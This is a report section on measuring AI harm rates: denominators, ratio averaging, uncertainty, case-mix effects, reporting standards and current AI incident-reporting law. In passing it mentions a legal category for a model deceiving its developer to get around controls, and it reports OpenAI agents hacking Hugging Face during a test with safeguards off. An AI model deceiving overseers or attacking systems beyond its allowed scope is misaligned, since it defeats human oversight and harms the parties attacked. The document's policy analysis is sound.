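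Some features, such as the length of a prompt, do not fall into natural groups. Economists study pay gaps with a regression method that can handle such features, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of it. More flexible versions exist, but according to *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), they can assign a difference to the wrong source. Sorting prompts into a few length bands is cruder but easier to check.

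### Trying other denominators

Even with a sound numerator, a rate can depend heavily on which measure of exposure the analyst chose as the denominator. The third step is to recompute the rate with every denominator that could plausibly count opportunities for the harm and check whether the ranking of systems changes.

There is a quick way to do this. System A has a lower harm rate than system B when N_A/D_A < N_B/D_B, which is the same as

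N_A/N_B < D_A/D_B

The left side is A's harms divided by B's, which is the same whichever denominator is used. A is safer by any measure of exposure for which A's exposure divided by B's is greater than that ratio. The table gives invented figures for two chatbots.

| | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 |
| Conversations | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |
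| Messages | 30,000,000 | 15,000,000 | 2 |

A has the lower rate per user and per message, and B has the lower rate per conversation. Both rankings are correct. They differ because B's users start twice as many conversations each, and those conversations are half as long. To call one chatbot safer, the analyst would have to argue, for example, that harm arises mainly from each message or mainly from each new conversation. If A had only 40 harmful replies, the multiple would be 0.89 and A would have the lower rate on all three measures.

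The rule also applies to one system over time. If harms rose by 33%, the rate fell for any denominator that grew by more than 33% and rose for any that grew by less. A developer who chooses the denominator after seeing these figures can often find one that gives a falling rate, so the list of plausible denominators should be fixed beforehand.

### Ratio of sums and mean of ratios

There are two ways to average the same two counts. Suppose there are K users, and user i receives xᵢ harmful replies to dᵢ prompts.

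ratio of sums = Σxᵢ ÷ Σdᵢ

mean of ratios = (1/K) × Σ(xᵢ/dᵢ)

Heavy users count for more in the ratio of sums, because it weights every prompt equally. The mean of ratios weights every user equally but leaves out anyone who sent no prompts, because their ratio would have a denominator of zero.

The ratio of sums and the mean of ratios can differ widely. Suppose 99 people each send 10 prompts and each get one harmful reply, while one automated account sends 9,010 prompts and gets none. The automated account lowers the ratio of sums from 10% to about 1% (99 in 10,000), but lowers the mean of ratios only to 9.9%. The mean of ratios is more easily diluted by new accounts. If 100 join and each sends one harmless prompt, it halves to 4.95%, while the ratio of sums hardly changes.

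The two can move in opposite directions. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an invented experiment on two users.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 200 of 300 = 67% | 20 of 24 = 83% |
| Second user | 10 of 30 = 33% | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Ratio of sums | 210 of 330 = 64% | 120 of 224 = 54% |
| Mean of ratios | 50% | 67% |

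If a high ratio is good, the new version is better for both users, yet the ratio of sums falls by 10 points. Kitagawa's formula splits that fall into a gain of 16.7 points from better rates and a loss of 26.7 from the change in mix, so here the procedure detects a real improvement that the ratio of sums doesn't show. Nie and colleagues treat a conflict between the two averages as a warning of Simpson's paradox. They recommend analysing each segment of users separately and monitoring the number of users and observations in each.

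Using Snap's data, Xie and colleagues compared speed metrics that weighted every event equally with versions that weighted every user equally. The two versions disagreed about whether there was a significant change, or about its direction, in roughly 10% of 8,338 comparisons.

That 10% is low partly because its denominator includes 7,419 comparisons in which neither method found a significant change. Among the 919 in which at least one method found a change, the two agreed in only 80. But a 5% significance threshold would produce about 417 false alarms per method by chance, and the methods found 485 and 527 changes, so much of the disagreement is probably noise. The methods rarely found significant changes in opposite directions, doing so in 13 cases.

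### How uncertain the ratio is

A ratio of two uncertain counts has its own margin of error, and the usual way to calculate it is the delta method, which treats division as a straight line close to the observed averages. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the variance of a ratio of sums R over K independent users as

Var(R) ≈ (s_x² − 2R·s_xd + R²·s_d²) ÷ (K·d̄²)

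where s_x² and s_d² are the variances of the two counts across users, s_xd is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) and d̄ is the average denominator per user. The square root is the standard error. If every user had the same d, the last two terms in the bracket would vanish.

Dividing by R² turns this into a rule about percentage errors:

(error of R)² ≈ (error of numerator)² + (error of denominator)² − 2 × (covariance of the two errors)

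A random denominator widens the ratio's confidence interval unless it tends to rise and fall with the numerator. Suppose a company records 100 incidents. If incidents occur independently, the count has a standard error of about 10%. If the company knows the exposure (the denominator) exactly, the 95% interval for the incident rate is about ±20%. If it has only an independent estimate of exposure with a standard error of 15%, the rate's standard error is √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18%, and the interval widens to about ±35%.

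Error in measuring exposure can change whether a fall in the rate is statistically significant. Suppose there are 100 incidents in each of two years and exposure grows by 43%, so the rate falls by 30%. If exposure is known exactly, that fall is about 2.5 standard errors from zero and would pass an ordinary significance test. If each year's exposure has an independent error of 15%, the fall is only 1.4 standard errors from zero and would not pass.

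The covariance term can cancel much of the extra width, as it does in the estimates of self-harm conversations, where the same user numbers determine both harm and exposure.

A more common mistake is to treat every reply as independent. Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of observations. Typical group sizes ranged from about 2 to about 30, and larger groups had higher success rates. Treating all the observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052 instead of the true 0.0090, so the intervals should have been 1.7 times as wide. The delta method gave 0.0091. A mixed-effects model, a popular alternative, also gave a good standard error, but it estimated the success rate at 0.547 when the ratio of sums was 0.667, because it weights the groups more equally.

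The same issue arises when an evaluator runs 61 prompts ten times each. The prompts are the independent units, so K is 61, not 610. Deng and colleagues advise keeping groups similar in size, since variation in group size makes small effects harder to detect. The approximation also needs enough data. In their tests on percentage changes, nominal 95% intervals had true coverage as low as 93% with 20 observations, but close to 95% with 200 or more. When harms are rare, the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of harms, so a rate based on three incidents needs an exact method however many users there were.

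Some analysts avoid the division. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) describes replacing N/D with N − cD, where c is a constant. If c is the old ratio, the result is positive exactly when the new ratio is higher, and ordinary tests for averages apply. This makes the statistics easier but doesn't correct a misleading denominator. In the example with 1,000 extra easy cases, N − cD is 80 − 0.06 × 2,000 = −40, which looks like 40 failures avoided.

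### What defeats the procedure

A rate can also fall because some conversations are no longer logged. Suppose a chatbot has 100 known harms in a million conversations. The next year, 200,000 of those conversations, which account for 40 of the harms, move to a private mode that keeps no logs. The logs now show 60 harms in 800,000 conversations, so the rate has fallen from 100 to 75 per million with no change in what happens to users. The first step would reveal the smaller denominator, but the second could not correct for it, because the missing conversations belong to no group. The analyst can only put bounds on what they contain or sample them with users' permission.

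**Coarse categories.** A change in the mix of cases within a group can look like a change in that group's failure rate. Suppose the 500 hard cases were 250 fairly hard ones, with a 4% failure rate, and 250 very hard ones, with a 16% failure rate. If the next test has 400 fairly hard and 100 very hard cases, and those two rates stay the same, the failure rate for "hard" cases falls from 10% to 6.4%. Kitagawa's formula would attribute that drop to an improvement in the system's failure rate on hard cases.

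Coarse groups can reverse a conclusion. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard studied the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870, as Keiding and Clayton describe. Doctors seemed to die more often than other men, with 341 deaths, 13% more than the 301 expected from the death rates for Danish men of the same ages. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts, the expected number rose to 392, so doctors had 13% fewer deaths than expected. The overall result still hid an excess among rural doctors, who had 74 deaths against an expected 53.

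Westergaard advised dividing the data into finer groups until further division stops changing the result. This is a good rule, but analysts cannot divide the data by a feature that nobody recorded, and small groups soon have too few failures to give reliable rates. An analyst can at least report how much of the improvement comes from lower rates within groups at two or three levels of detail. If that amount shrinks each time the groups get finer, it may well shrink further.

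**Changed definitions.** Suppose a company finds 120 harmful replies in a sample of 10,000, then narrows its definition of "harmful" and finds 95 in the next 10,000. The rate appears to fall from 1.2% to 0.95%. But if only 90 of the original 120 meet the new definition, the rate under that definition has risen from 0.9% to 0.95%. The company can check for this by judging one period's replies under both definitions, but only if it kept the replies and not just the counts. Changing the definition of a user, a conversation or an agent affects the denominator in the same way.

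### What an outsider can check

Someone outside the company rarely has individual cases. Kitagawa's method does not need them, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, since it uses only each group's rate and share. Developers often publish the rates without the shares, but with two groups an outsider can work out the shares. If the overall rate is R and the groups have rates r_easy and r_hard, then

share of easy cases = (r_hard − R) ÷ (r_hard − r_easy)

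In the main example, this gives (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 50% before and (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 75% after, so a reader can calculate the change in mix from the published rates alone. If the 4% was rounded from anything between 3.5% and 4.5%, the new share is between 69% and 81%, still clearly above 50%.

With three or more groups, one equation isn't enough to find the unknown shares, but it is still possible to calculate a minimum for how much of the improvement comes from mix. The rate part is a weighted average of the changes within groups, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If the overall failure rate falls by 2 points and no group's rate falls by more than 0.5 points, at least 1.5 points of the fall must come from mix. In the extreme case, the overall rate improves even though every group gets worse.

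If two ratios share a numerator, dividing one by the other shows how their denominators changed relative to each other. Suppose a company reports that harms per conversation have halved while harms per user have not changed. Dividing harms per user by harms per conversation gives conversations per user, which must have doubled. The company may have made each conversation safer, or its users may have added many short, harmless ones, but the average user experiences as much harm as before.

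Readers cannot run any of these checks if a report gives only a headline ratio for each period. A fall from 6% to 4% could mean that the system improved, that the mix of cases became easier, or that the system got worse while the mix became much easier. Without the counts, readers also cannot calculate the margin of error.

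## Reporting totals alongside ratios: practice and regulation

Outsiders could run most of those checks if companies published a few more counts. The same problem has come up in climate accounting and medicine, and both fields have standards for what to report alongside a ratio.

### Emissions and clinical trials

A company can report its greenhouse gas emissions as a total, in tonnes, or as an intensity, such as tonnes emitted per tonne of product. If a cement maker cuts emissions per tonne of cement by 10% while output grows by 30%, its total emissions rise by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17).

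The corporate standard of the *Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (World Resources Institute and World Business Council for Sustainable Development, 2004) requires companies to report their total emissions and makes reporting emissions intensity optional. Companies must also list any facilities or operations they leave out. They pick a base year for comparison and recalculate that year's emissions after a major change in their structure or methods.

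If a firm that emits 100,000 tonnes a year sells a factory responsible for 40,000 of them, its emissions appear to fall by 40%, although the factory is still running under a new owner. Under the standard, the firm also removes the factory's emissions from the base year, so it compares 60,000 tonnes with 60,000. This applies the fixed-set test to a company's boundaries. The firm does not recalculate the base year for ordinary growth or decline, so it still gets credit for a lower total if it cuts its own production.

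British rules introduced in 2013 require quoted companies to publish their annual emissions and at least one ratio of emissions to a measure of activity. Each company chooses its own ratio. It must also repeat the previous year's figures as first disclosed, so the rules protect less well than the Protocol against a change of boundaries.

Some evidence suggests that the British rules reduced emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared industrial sites owned by companies under the rules with sites owned by other companies. Emissions at the sites owned by companies under the rules fell by about 8% relative to the others. The data came from the EU's carbon market, which already covered both groups, so the fall was not an artifact of the new company reports. But the rules introduced reporting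 of totals and ratios at the same time, so the study cannot show which of them mattered.

Medicine has an equivalent problem when results are reported only as relative effects. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke might lower it from 20% to 10% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. In the first case it prevents a stroke in one of every 10 patients treated, and in the second in one of every 10,000. *Ratio measures in leading medical journals* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2006) examined 222 articles whose abstracts reported a ratio and found that 68% of the abstracts did not give the underlying absolute risks.

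The CONSORT guideline, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, has recommended since 2010 that trials with yes-or-no outcomes report both absolute and relative effects. It also asks for the number of participants in each analysis, which it calls the denominator, and for the losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons. These figures let a reader trace every patient from the start of the trial to the final percentage.

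CONSORT's influence comes from the journals that endorse it, not from law. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Endorsing journals may also have had better editors to begin with. The search for studies ended in March 2010, when the advice on absolute effects first appeared, so the review is not evidence that this advice worked.

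### What AI law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. It requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

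Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and any related pattern of near misses. These reports could supply a numerator, and sometimes the number of people affected, but the required details do not include how many people used the model. A separate part of the code, Measure 3.5, commits companies to monitoring their models after release.

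For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start date for Article 73. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed the Act's timetable.

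Sources disagree about what the new timetable means for these two articles. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says that incident reporting will start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to one group of those products. The sources probably differ because the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, while the monitoring and reporting duties are in another chapter. If so, the duties may already formally apply but have little practical effect until the definitions also apply.

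California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is already in force, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the number of users, runs or people affected.

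The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen model or from losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Almost none of the estimated 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2025 would qualify.

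The fourth category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability with safeguards turned off. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that test was designed to elicit what the agents did. This incident, the most severe OpenAI had seen, might therefore raise California's count by one or not at all.

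New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four fields and the same definition of a critical safety incident, but it requires developers to report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so New York could ask for exposure data without passing another law.

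| Rule | Counts | Exposure | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code's incident rules | One report per serious incident | Not required | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Depends on what the company monitors | Not specified | Mainly the company |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Depends on the company's monitoring plan | Not specified | The company, and authorities that ask |
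| AI Act, Article 73 | One report per serious incident | Not required | National authorities |
| California, SB 53 | One report per critical incident | Not required | Emergency office; yearly summary to the Legislature and Governor from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | One report per critical incident | Not required, but the office could add it | Financial services office; yearly summary to the Governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |

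Both states exempt individual reports from public records requests. Their yearly summaries must contain "anonymized and aggregated information", which need not include a count of incidents. Even if a summary gives a count, incidents this serious should be so rare that a rise from two to four could easily be chance.

Mengesha and colleagues claim that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies a method for analysing the data. That appears to be correct, and the two state laws don't specify one either. A common EU template for monitoring plans might have filled part of the gap, but a Council of the EU summary lists the removal of a harmonised plan among the changes proposed for the amending law. In healthcare, according to Santoro, no major regulator has established a way to convert counts of adverse events involving AI into rates.

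Mengesha and colleagues' wider survey of the law needs some correction. They wrote that no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. But Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a 2023 Chinese rule requiring generative AI services to report illegal content to the government. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for the largest models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

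SB 53 and the RAISE Act each have one provision that might apply to a misleading ratio, a ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that narrowed its definition of a dangerous reply and then advertised a lower rate of dangerous replies could conceivably break that rule. However, both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a correctly calculated percentage would often qualify.

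### A minimum report

A short report could supply what these laws leave out. For every safety ratio that a company publishes, it would give:

1. the numerator
2. the denominator
3. the definition of each, including any change since the last report
4. the number of cases excluded, with reasons
5. coverage
6. the total number of people affected
7. both periods recomputed under one definition

The exclusions come from CONSORT and the recomputation from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. There seems to be some demand for this kind of information. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk and safety, and 95% said they would use other people's analyses of incident trends if the methods were sound. Twenty-nine of the 44 had also been interviewed for the project, so they may have been more sympathetic than most.

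Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, and a program checks the conversations for harmful advice. The company announces that its harm rate fell from 0.50% in the first quarter to 0.30% in the second, a drop of 40%. Its minimum report might look like this.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition behind the announced rate | Advice that contradicts medical guidelines | Advice that contradicts guidelines and could cause serious injury |
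| Harmful conversations, as announced | 9,500 | 8,400 |
| Medical conversations checked | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Excluded because private mode keeps no logs | 60,000 | 560,000 |
| Excluded because the program cannot read the language | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| Coverage | 95% | 78% |
| Harmful conversations, second-quarter definition | 6,650 | 8,400 |
| Rate, second-quarter definition | 0.35% | 0.30% |
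| Users affected, second-quarter definition | 5,900 | 7,600 |

Three-quarters of the announced fall came from the narrower definition, which lowers the first quarter's rate from 0.50% to 0.35%. To recompute that rate, the company only has to recheck the 9,500 conversations it had already flagged, because every conversation that meets the narrower definition also met the old one.

The remaining fall, from 0.35% to 0.30%, may be real, but the number of harmful conversations found rose by 26% and the number of users affected rose by 29%. Both counts are too low because they omit the excluded conversations. If those were harmful at the same rate as the rest, there would be about 7,000 harmful conversations in the first quarter and 10,800 in the second, a rise of 54%.

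The drop in coverage also casts some doubt on the fall in the rate. If the first quarter's excluded conversations resembled the others, as assumed earlier, its overall rate was 0.35%. The second quarter's overall rate would be the same if 4,200 of its 800,000 excluded conversations (0.525%) were harmful, which is 1.75 times the rate among the conversations the program checked. A difference of that size is possible, because people may well save their most sensitive questions for private mode.

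A fuller report would add counts for each type of medical question, so that readers could separate the effect of better answers from the effect of an easier mix of questions. It would also include the checking program's error rate.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies often treat usage figures as confidential, as most of the robotaxi companies did when a senator asked about remote assistance. A rival could use the number of medical conversations to estimate a product's market share or to plan a competing product.

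Withholding only the denominator would not keep it secret. Anyone who knows there were 8,400 harmful conversations and a rate of 0.30% can divide the count by the rate to get the total, 2.8 million conversations. A company that publishes the rate but wants to hide the total must therefore also hide or blur the number of harmful conversations.

One solution is to publish a range for each total. Suppose the company says only that it checked between 1 and 2 million conversations in the first quarter and between 2 and 5 million in the second. At rates of 0.35% and 0.30%, the number of harmful conversations was between 3,500 and 7,000 in the first quarter and between 6,000 and 15,000 in the second. The ranges overlap, so a reader cannot be sure that the number rose.

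An index would work better for trends. The company could set the first quarter's checked conversations at 100 and report the second quarter's as 147. Multiplying 1.47 by 0.30/0.35 gives 1.26, so readers would learn that harmful conversations rose by 26% without learning how many there were. But an index alone does not distinguish a rise from 10 to 13 from a rise from 10,000 to 12,600. Publishing a wide range for the total alongside the index would give readers a rough idea of scale.

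Companies could also file exact numbers confidentially with a regulator, which would publish totals for the industry. California and New York already protect incident reports this way. But when few companies file, an industry total can reveal individual figures. If only two file, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's.

Confidential filing can also lead readers to count incidents more than once. A developer may have to report the same incident in California, New York and Illinois, and a reader who added up the three anonymised state summaries would count it three times. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which could also help them spot duplicates.

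Companies have a weaker case for keeping broad measures of use secret than detailed ones. OpenAI has announced ChatGPT's weekly users, and Waymo has published its weekly miles and rides. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Outsiders could use a figure for total users to check whether a claimed change in exposure was plausible, though it would not reveal how many people ask medical questions.

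### Large and small providers

Totals are a poor way to compare large and small providers, but the minimum report also includes the rate, which readers can use instead. A regulator that fined companies in proportion to their totals would still penalise them for being large, but that would be a flaw in how it set the fines, not in the reporting of totals.

Size is a more reasonable basis for deciding who has to report. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of their affiliates. A company therefore cannot avoid those duties by dividing its products among subsidiaries that each fall below the threshold.

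Reporting could be a heavier burden for small providers than for large ones, because the precision of an estimated rate depends mainly on the number of conversations sampled and very little on the company's total. Suppose two companies, one with a million conversations and one with a billion, each have people review a random 10,000. At two minutes per conversation, each review takes about 330 hours. If each company finds 30 harmful conversations, each estimates a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.43%. The large company gets the same precision for a thousandth of the work per conversation it handles. Regulators could let small companies report once a year instead of every quarter, which would spread out the work without changing the content of the reports.

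### Companies that look hardest for problems

Some ratios make a company look worse the harder it searches for problems, just as raw totals do. One example is the share of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found with AI. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The fixed share is 217 out of 5,083, or 4.3%.

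If Anthropic had stopped after reporting 1,000 flaws, and the same 217 had been fixed, the share fixed would be 21.7%. That is about five times the actual share, but maintainers would know of 4,083 fewer flaws. The share also depends heavily on the maintainers, who usually have to write and release the fixes.

Timing also distorts the share of reported flaws that have been fixed, as it does the share that attackers exploit. Suppose a company reports 100 flaws in January, and maintainers fix 50 of them within 90 days. At the end of April, it reports another 1,000. The fixed share immediately drops from 50% to 4.5% (50 of 1,100), although nobody has had time to work on the new reports. If maintainers fix half of the new flaws within 90 days, the share fixed in that time is the same as before, but the number of fixes is ten times larger. A better measure is the share of each month's reports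 that maintainers fix within 90 days, published with the number of fixes and the number of flaws still open.

VulnCheck's criticism is still partly valid. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and thousands of open reports may be more than maintainers can handle. The number still open is useful evidence of that backlog, but it is evidence that Anthropic should have searched less only if the extra reports delayed more important fixes.

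Harm rates have a similar problem, which companies can largely solve by reporting the share of conversations they checked. Suppose companies A and B each run a chatbot that has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Company A checks a random half and finds 500 harmful conversations, while company B checks a random 1% and finds 10.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
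| Checked | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful conversations found | 500 | 10 |
| Found, as a share of all conversations | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Found, as a share of those checked | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Coverage | 50% | 1% |

B looks 50 times safer when the denominator is all conversations, but the two companies' rates are equal when it is checked conversations. The coverage figures also show that A's rate is based on far more evidence. This comparison is valid only if both companies choose which conversations to check at random. If A concentrates on the riskiest ones, its rate will be higher than B's, so it should publish the results of a random sample separately.

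Many incidents are found through complaints or accidents, so there is no list of checked cases to use as a denominator. This makes coverage harder to measure, but comparing independent sources can help. Suppose a company's monitor finds 80 incidents and users report 50, with 40 on both lists. The monitor caught 40 of the 50 that users reported, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 in total. The two lists contain 90 different incidents, so about 10 would be missing from both. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists.

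Incident reporting can achieve high coverage. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator's records include 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

Current AI laws do little to encourage this kind of searching. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour period begins when a developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer that never looks may so have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They also note that after OpenAI's security tests went wrong in the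 summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

Penalties can make the problem worse. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines would discourage voluntary reports, so they suggest separate reporting systems for helping an industry learn and for holding companies accountable. According to act legal, the European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

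Regulators could also require a minimum amount of searching for incidents. If every large provider had to review a random sample of a fixed size each quarter, a company could not keep its count low by choosing not to look. The rule would not cover models that people download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of such models can see little of the incidents their models cause, so reports would also have to come from the businesses that build products with them.
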